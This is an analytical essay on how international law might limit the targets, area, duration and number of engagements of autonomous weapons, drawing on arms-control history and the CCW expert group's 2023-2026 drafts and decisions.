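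The farming case contains one of these differences. The northern half of the district accounts for 3.6 of the 4.5 expected successes, so it can make the total look good if the commander's legal adviser assesses the district as one attack. If he has to justify each strike separately, he must justify those in the south without counting the northern successes, and in the south one mistake is likely for every five successes. Scenario exercises can reveal such a difference before allies fight together. They would be even more useful if they included numbers, because two advisers who agree that a risk must not be "excessive" may find that one means 0.02 and the other means 2.

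### What tests can establish and what only use will show

Before the attack, testers can show the software hundreds of harvesters, excavators and burnt-out cars from different angles. They can feed the aircraft a false position to see whether it stops, cut the radio link in the middle of a search, and time how long an operator takes to call off a strike. With the results, the reviewer no longer has to assume the 1%, but he still has to ask whether the test countryside resembled the area of the attack.

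The best rehearsal for the farming district would be to fly the aircraft over it with the missiles unable to fire, and have people check every object it would have attacked. One flight would reveal a tenfold error in the density estimate almost at once. It would test the software much less well, because 20 look-alikes are too few to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% one. Repeating the flight might not help, because the aircraft could encounter the same 20 tractors each time. Flying over the district would also give the enemy a chance to see the aircraft and move the tanks.

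The enemy's response is the main thing no test can establish. After the first attack, crews may hide tanks in barns, weld farm equipment onto them, set out decoys or park within 150 metres of a house because they have noticed that nothing there gets hit. Each of these changes a number in the calculation. Some farmers will also leave, and others may harvest at night to avoid the fighting.

Experience in use is slow to correct small errors in the estimated rate of wrong engagements. If the true rate is 0.2 per flight, there is about a 13% chance that ten flights will all be free of errors. Ten clean flights are therefore weak evidence that the rate is lower than 0.2, although they would rule out a rate of 2. The commander also has to know that the flights were clean, which again takes evidence independent of the software, and nobody on her side may be able to inspect wrecks on enemy-held land.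 She would need someone to study footage of every strike, and a rule that suspends further flights when that person finds a mistake.

Directive 3000.09 has a similar requirement. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in the environment, the data or the use of the weapon that could contribute to failures. It is uncertain how far practice will follow the directive. In October 2026 GAO reported on ten Pentagon projects that use AI, some to identify targets and others for surveillance or planning. Three of the ten officials who answered did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, some of the projects were at an early stage, and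 not all were weapons. But six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and a team would need monitoring to find out whether it had judged those risks correctly.

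## Writing the limits into international rules

The reviewer in the farming case could recommend the northern woods because he knew how few harvesters were there. People who draft an international instrument have to write for every district and every army, and for weapons that nobody has built yet. They can set fixed maximums for hours, square kilometres or engagements, or they can impose a duty that depends on the circumstances, such as limiting the duration as far as necessary to foresee the weapon's effects.

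### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a fixed number a rule and a duty that depends on circumstances a standard. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. Louis Kaplow, an American law professor, argued in 1992 that they differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone drives, whereas under a standard drivers have to guess and a judge decides afterwards. A good rule takes a lot of work to write, so rules suit similar cases that arise often, while standards suit rare or varied ones.

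Autonomous weapons search for anything from seconds, for a sensor-fuzed submunition, to months, for a moored torpedo. This range seems to favour a standard over a fixed time limit, but only if courts eventually make the standard specific. National courts hear thousands of speeding cases, whereas international courts rarely rule on single attacks and states publish few of their legal reviews. A duty to limit the operating time "as necessary" might still be almost as vague twenty years after signature.

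A numerical limit is clearer from the start than the standard. An officer can check a 30-minute limit against a clock without consulting a lawyer, and a foreign government that learns of a 50-minute search can identify the breach. Under the standard, one officer acting in good faith might allow ten minutes for the valley and another might allow four hours.

A single numerical limit suits few places. Suppose a treaty allowed any autonomous weapon to search 10 km² of land for 30 minutes. In a desert where one person an hour appears in every 1,000 km², the formula for civilian entries gives a 0.5% chance that anybody walks in. Near a village where five people an hour enter each square kilometre, 25 would arrive on average. The limit would be stricter than necessary in the desert and dangerously loose near the village.

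States can also evade numerical limits and general standards in different ways. Under a 30-minute limit on searching, an army could stop each search at 29 minutes and reactivate the munition at once, or describe the first hour of searching as transit. The drafters would have to define activation and searching closely, and each definition would create another loophole. A standard has no exact threshold to exploit, but a government can judge its own conduct leniently and be hard to prove wrong. Numerical limits are therefore better at restraining a careless commander in an army that means to obey than a government that means to cheat.

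### The 400-gram limit

States have set numerical limits on weapons since the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russia had developed a rifle bullet that exploded on hard surfaces, meant for blowing up ammunition wagons, and then a version that also exploded in a human body. It did not want to use the new bullet or have it used against its own troops, so it called a conference. The signatories renounced, in wars among themselves, any explosive or incendiary projectile weighing less than 400 grams. Their reason, given in the preamble, was that weapons should not uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men.

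The weight limit separated rifle bullets from artillery shells, which the delegates did not want to restrict. It had nothing to do with suffering, but a soldier or manufacturer could apply it with a set of scales. Histories of artillery often attribute the popularity of the 37-millimetre shell, which weighed about 450 grams, to the limit.

In the First World War, pilots fired explosive and incendiary bullets at balloons and airships to destroy the craft. Jurists who drafted rules for air warfare in 1923 proposed to permit such ammunition by or against aircraft. Today many armed forces fire 20-millimetre explosive shells that weigh about 100 grams, and few governments regard this as a breach. According to the ICRC, the rule that survives in customary law bans the use against people of bullets that explode in the body.

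The 400-gram limit failed within fifty years, but the purpose behind it has lasted for more than 150. This is a reason to write down the purpose beside any number, so that later governments can tell which uses the drafters cared about. It is not a strong argument against numbers, since the limit did stop armies from equipping infantry with exploding bullets while rifles were the main danger. The signatories foresaw the problem and reserved the right to reach a new understanding when science improved weapons, but they never revised the figure.

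### Five conditions at once

The Convention on Cluster Munitions uses numbers more carefully. Article 2 exempts a munition from the ban only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The same sentence gives the purpose of these conditions, which is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from duds.

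Each condition excludes weapons that the others would allow. The minimum weight rules out a grenade packed with nine tiny bomblets, and the requirement to detect a target rules out nine heavy bombs that simply fall. The BONUS shell, which carries two submunitions of more than six kilograms each, meets the conditions. The American CBU-105 bomb also releases warheads that search for vehicles, but it has 40 of them, which is too many and can be checked from a drawing of the bomb. American officials defended it by pointing to a failure rate below 1% in tests, but that figure doesn't matter under the convention.

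The Convention on Cluster Munitions still leaves much to judgement. It sets no limit on how often a submunition "designed to detect and engage" a target may detect the wrong thing, so a maker can meet that requirement with a mediocre sensor. The drafters set numerical limits only for properties that can be measured in a warehouse, not for how the sensor behaves. Russia, China and the United States have not joined.

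### The wording in Geneva, 2023 to 2026

The CCW expert group has so far chosen general standards. Its 2023 report agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. The words "should" and "when necessary" leave each state to decide whether limits are needed, so Robotic Warfare Blog (2023) overstates the measures when it calls them obligations that would force changes in procurement if states took them seriously.

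The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 was more detailed. It listed five measures by which states "should ensure" human judgement and control, and three of them include limits.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Limit | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| B | Types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, as parts of "scale" | How much of each, and whether a state must limit all four |
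| D | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization | Failure rate and back-up |
| E | A "defined perimeter" and use only against "military objects" | Size of the perimeter and meaning of "military objects" |

The draft's term "military objects" differs from Protocol I's "military objectives". A lawyer could read it as covering only things like tanks, or any lawful target, or even as excluding soldiers, because they are not objects. The draft also prohibited, without using "should", autonomous weapons whose effects in attack users cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". It thus stated the most general duty firmly and used "should" for the specific limits, as one would expect from states that agree on a principle but not on the restrictions it would place on them.

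By July 2026 the list of measures had shrunk from five to four. The ICRC objected that the restriction to military objectives had been dropped, and the defined perimeter appears to have been dropped too. The other limits remained when the last session opened. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, listed restrictions on "scale, type of target, time, space, and number of engagements" in paragraph 36.

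The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised text on 3 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, he describes one of the measures, probably the clause on limits, as essentially the 2023 language, clarified to make it operational. He also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", which the United Kingdom had recommended because legal reviewers know the term. The new word is a little more familiar but not much more exact for a unit that retrains its drones every few weeks.

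The same revision dropped a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair removed it because some delegations refused "shall", which is treaty language, and he thought "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. The loss was practical as well as symbolic, because it is easier to inspect how weapons are made than how they are used in battle.

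The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The chair later told a preparatory meeting for the review conference that the elements require control and human judgement and specify how people exercise them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch noted that the final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that it covers only IHL, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole.

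Neither account quotes the adopted clause on engagement limits. The authoritative wording is in the group's final report, which UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The drafts are not a reliable guide to that wording, because delegations reworked the paragraphs on human control in informal meetings during the last two days. The limits are not on the list of losses, which is a weak sign that they survived in some form, but it does not show which ones survived or with what verb. Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that the measures to reduce harm to civilians seemed diluted (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

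### An argument about time inside the definition

Limits on area and time also came up in discussion of the definition. The draft definition excluded weapons sent against a specific target or group of targets that people had chosen. Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland saw this as a loophole. According to a United Nations transcript, Ireland said that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the system operates in space and time. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Germany, Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand were open to this.

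If the exclusion does not account for time, an army could launch a missile at "that tank company", let it search for an hour, and claim that no limits on autonomous weapons apply. The old anti-ship Tomahawk illustrates this problem, since it was aimed at one ship but could attack another.

Delegations also disagreed about where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", because "a specific group of targets" might let the weapon choose within a broad category. The chair kept the second phrase but, before adoption, recorded the understanding that the attackers must have determined the group themselves, such as a formation they have identified, according to a United Nations transcript. This addresses most of Bangladesh's concern but not Ireland's, since a formation can move off and another can take its place.

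### What governments want

The ICRC considered the July draft sufficient to start negotiating a treaty in 2027, but insisted that any treaty add its two further limits, on people and on objects that are not military by nature. It also asked states to keep the detail in the measures for human control.

Austria wanted the same next step. It said the adopted text fell well below its expectations, complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. It also argued for common rules on the ground that many national interpretations would undermine the law. Brazil called the September draft a compromise that states could agree on and opposed weakening it further.

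Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. This position rules out a common numerical limit and leaves little room for a common list. The United States objected less to the subject matter. It asked that the text state existing law accurately and clearly mark anything beyond it, and said the draft balanced prohibitions and regulation well. But it sought flexibility on human judgement and, according to Reuters, prefers national guidelines to a treaty.

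The American point about accuracy should be addressed, because a list that mixes law with advice can weaken both. If a state accepts a limit on duration as one of several optional measures, it may later argue that IHL never required one. The drafters could easily prevent this by adding a sentence that preserves existing duties.

Türkiye joined the consensus conditionally. It is not a party to Protocol I, and it stated for the record that every "must" in the text binds a state only to the extent of its existing obligations. It also said that the work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. In another United Nations transcript, a different delegation objected to a phrase about keeping the capacity to give effect to human judgement throughout a system's operation. In its view, the phrase implied constant control and contradicted the notion of autonomy. The objection is fair if the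 phrase requires a live radio link, but weaker if limits set beforehand and a reliable timer count as giving effect to human judgement. A drafter could state in the text that they do.

The United Kingdom and China stood between these camps. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that built on the elements and could command broad support, but it did not commit to a legal form. China supported developing rules within the CCW through a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2022 it had proposed banning only a narrow class of weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped once they were running. That definition would leave most existing weapons outside the ban, and engagement limits would hardly matter for the weapons it covered.

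### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formally negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

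The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. After arguing over a few words until past four in the morning, the conference gave the expert group two more years to produce an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak reports that the conference settled on "develop". According to Anews, the group may recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) quotes an unnamed diplomat from a country that wants new law, who found the result disappointing but thought it could have been much worse.

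The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called it an important achievement after more than ten years. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a United Nations General Assembly committee the month before. That figure is larger than the 100 partly because a state can vote for negotiating "an instrument" without wanting a binding one.

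In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) used a new dataset and text analysis to study the bargaining, and found that several great powers consistently oppose new rules and that weaker states respond by forming coalitions. Consensus normally pushes parties to concede and converge, but he concludes that these two patterns together hinder that process. If he is right, two more years of talks in the same forum will probably produce a text based on standards, since a standard lets both sides sign without agreeing on any particular case.

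Some observers and former officers therefore want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW. Dissatisfaction with the CCW's 1996 mines protocol led to the separately negotiated 1997 mine ban, and the 2008 cluster munitions convention also came from a separate process. In 2011 CCW members tried to adopt their own protocol on cluster munitions, which would have banned those made before 1980. About 50 states rejected it as weaker than the 2008 convention. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could contain numerical limits, but probably without Russia and the United States, whose weapons it would most need to cover.

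### Checking that states keep to the limits

Most engagement limits are harder to verify than limits on missile launchers, which inspectors can count, because they exist only as software settings and orders. A munition set to search for 30 minutes looks the same as one set for nine hours, and a technician can change the setting after inspectors leave. Removing a time limit from a thousand drones might take an afternoon, whereas rebuilding a scrapped missile force takes months or years, during which rivals may notice.

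The September definition covers any system that can identify, select and engage targets by itself. Outsiders can sometimes establish this capability from wreckage, as Ukrainian technicians did when they found V2U drones without parts for an operator's link. Wreckage is much less likely to show what area the user had set for the attack.

Records could fill part of the gap. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of every engagement, including evidence that a person had authorised it. The state would hold the record and publish only a short code calculated from it. If anyone later questioned a strike, the state would open that one record, and others could use the code to check whether it had been altered. The same method could cover engagement limits. The area, time, target profile and cap are in a file on the ground before launch,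 so they survive when the munition destroys itself.

The code proves that a record is unchanged, but not that it was accurate to begin with or that the army made one for every flight. An investigator who has a serial number from a fragment could ask for the matching record, and a missing one would be suspicious. States will also resist disclosing records, because an enemy could learn from the settings how to deceive a weapon. Delegations are still far apart, as their argument over traceability showed. According to a United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom said traceability concerns reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and suggested referring only to explainability. The adopted text mentions neither traceability nor explainability.

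A record is also more useful when the rule sets a numerical limit. If the rule caps a search at 30 minutes and the record shows that it lasted 47, the breach is plain. If the rule only requires that the duration be limited as necessary, it is still open to dispute whether 47 minutes was too long.

Inspectors can measure hardware caps, such as a small fuel tank that limits flight time or a magazine that limits the number of engagements, without relying on anyone's files. But the tank must also hold enough fuel to reach the target area. A munition that flies 100 km at 150 km/h takes 40 minutes to get there, so it needs 70 minutes of fuel to search for 30. If launched from 10 km away with the same fuel, it could search for 66 minutes. Hardware cannot enforce a boundary on a map, and a workshop can extend an electric munition's flight by fitting a larger battery.

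National reporting is the easiest substitute and the closest to what the CCW group discussed. The December draft encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The United Kingdom considered this exchange the most valuable part of the clause because it could build confidence in the standards other states apply. Türkiye stated that nothing in the final report requires anyone to share source code or training data. A national report can leave these out and still list the conditions that a review placed on a weapon, such as "armoured vehicles only" or "no more than one hour". Other states could compare these conditions with footage from later wars, though governments that fear embarrassment will report little.

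The lack of inspectors should not count too heavily against the limits, since most of IHL has none either. Compliance with the ban on shooting prisoners, for example, depends on training, discipline, reputation and occasional trials. Compliance is harder to secure here because a state that observes a time limit gives up some military advantage and may suspect its enemy of ignoring it. That suspicion is strongest for limits that put an army at the greatest disadvantage when its communications are jammed, such as a ban on extending the search without fresh authorisation, and weakest for limits an army would want anyway, such as keeping munitions away from its own troops.

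### Combining a duty with ceilings

A drafter can combine a general duty with fixed ceilings. The duty would require users to limit target types, area, time, number of engagements and setting as far as necessary to foresee and control the effects of each attack. An annex would set the ceilings for named classes of weapon. The 1996 mines protocol already works this way, with general duties for all mines and fixed periods for some. The ceilings below are invented to show how such an annex might look.

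| Class | Ceiling in the annex | How a known case would fare |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-fuzed submunitions | 5 hectares and one minute each | BONUS, at 3.2 hectares, complies |
| Loitering munitions used over land | 5 km²-hours per activation, and no more than one hour | 10 km² for 30 minutes just complies; nine hours over 100 km² is 180 times too much |
| Guns defending ships | Only uncrewed munitions in flight within 5 km; no cap on engagements | A gun firing at incoming missiles complies |
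| Moored anti-submarine weapons | 90 days, in deep water only | A mine set for six months fails |

The unit of km²-hours multiplies the search area by the time. A commander can search a smaller area for longer without changing the expected number of civilian arrivals, provided civilians arrive at the same rate per square kilometre everywhere. Without the separate limit of one hour, she could watch half a square kilometre for ten hours, even if it contained a busy road junction where civilians arrive more often. The ceiling also has to apply to the whole activation, or 40 munitions could use 5 km²-hours each.

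Such ceilings would forbid some good attacks. In the farming case, the plan for the northern woods was far better than the plan for the whole district, and was expected to produce 144 successes for each mistake. Searching those 25 km² would take about 20 minutes, or 8.3 km²-hours, so the commander would have to split the attack into two activations and look at the woods again in between. She could do that fairly easily with a drone, but it would be much harder if the enemy had shot the drone down.

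Commanders may mistake a numerical ceiling for permission. An officer who has kept to 5 km²-hours over a market town may believe she has done all the law requires. The wording of the general duty would have to make clear that staying below the ceiling does not prove compliance with the duty. Even so, busy staffs tend to check the number and skip the judgement, so the ceilings should be low enough that the attacks they allow would be tolerable in ordinary countryside.

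Weapon classes can also be hard to tell apart. Makers could call a munition a "reconnaissance drone with a warhead", and a munition that lands beside a road begins to resemble a mine. The annex should therefore define classes by what a weapon does after activation, as the ICRC does in its definition of autonomous weapons. Unlisted weapons could fall under a strict default limit until the parties agree on another. A state with a new kind of weapon would then have a reason to describe it to the others, because the strict limit would otherwise stay in place.

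The numerical limits will go out of date, as the 400-gram limit did. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change technical details in its annexes by a simpler procedure than a full amendment, and in 2019 they used it to add the family of nerve agents involved in the Salisbury poisoning the year before. With a similar procedure, parties to a treaty on autonomous weapons could tighten the ceiling for loitering munitions if faster aircraft appeared, or relax it after tests of better recognition software. A body that decides only by consensus would rarely make either change, so the annex would need a voting rule, and states that insist on consensus in Geneva would have to agree to that first.
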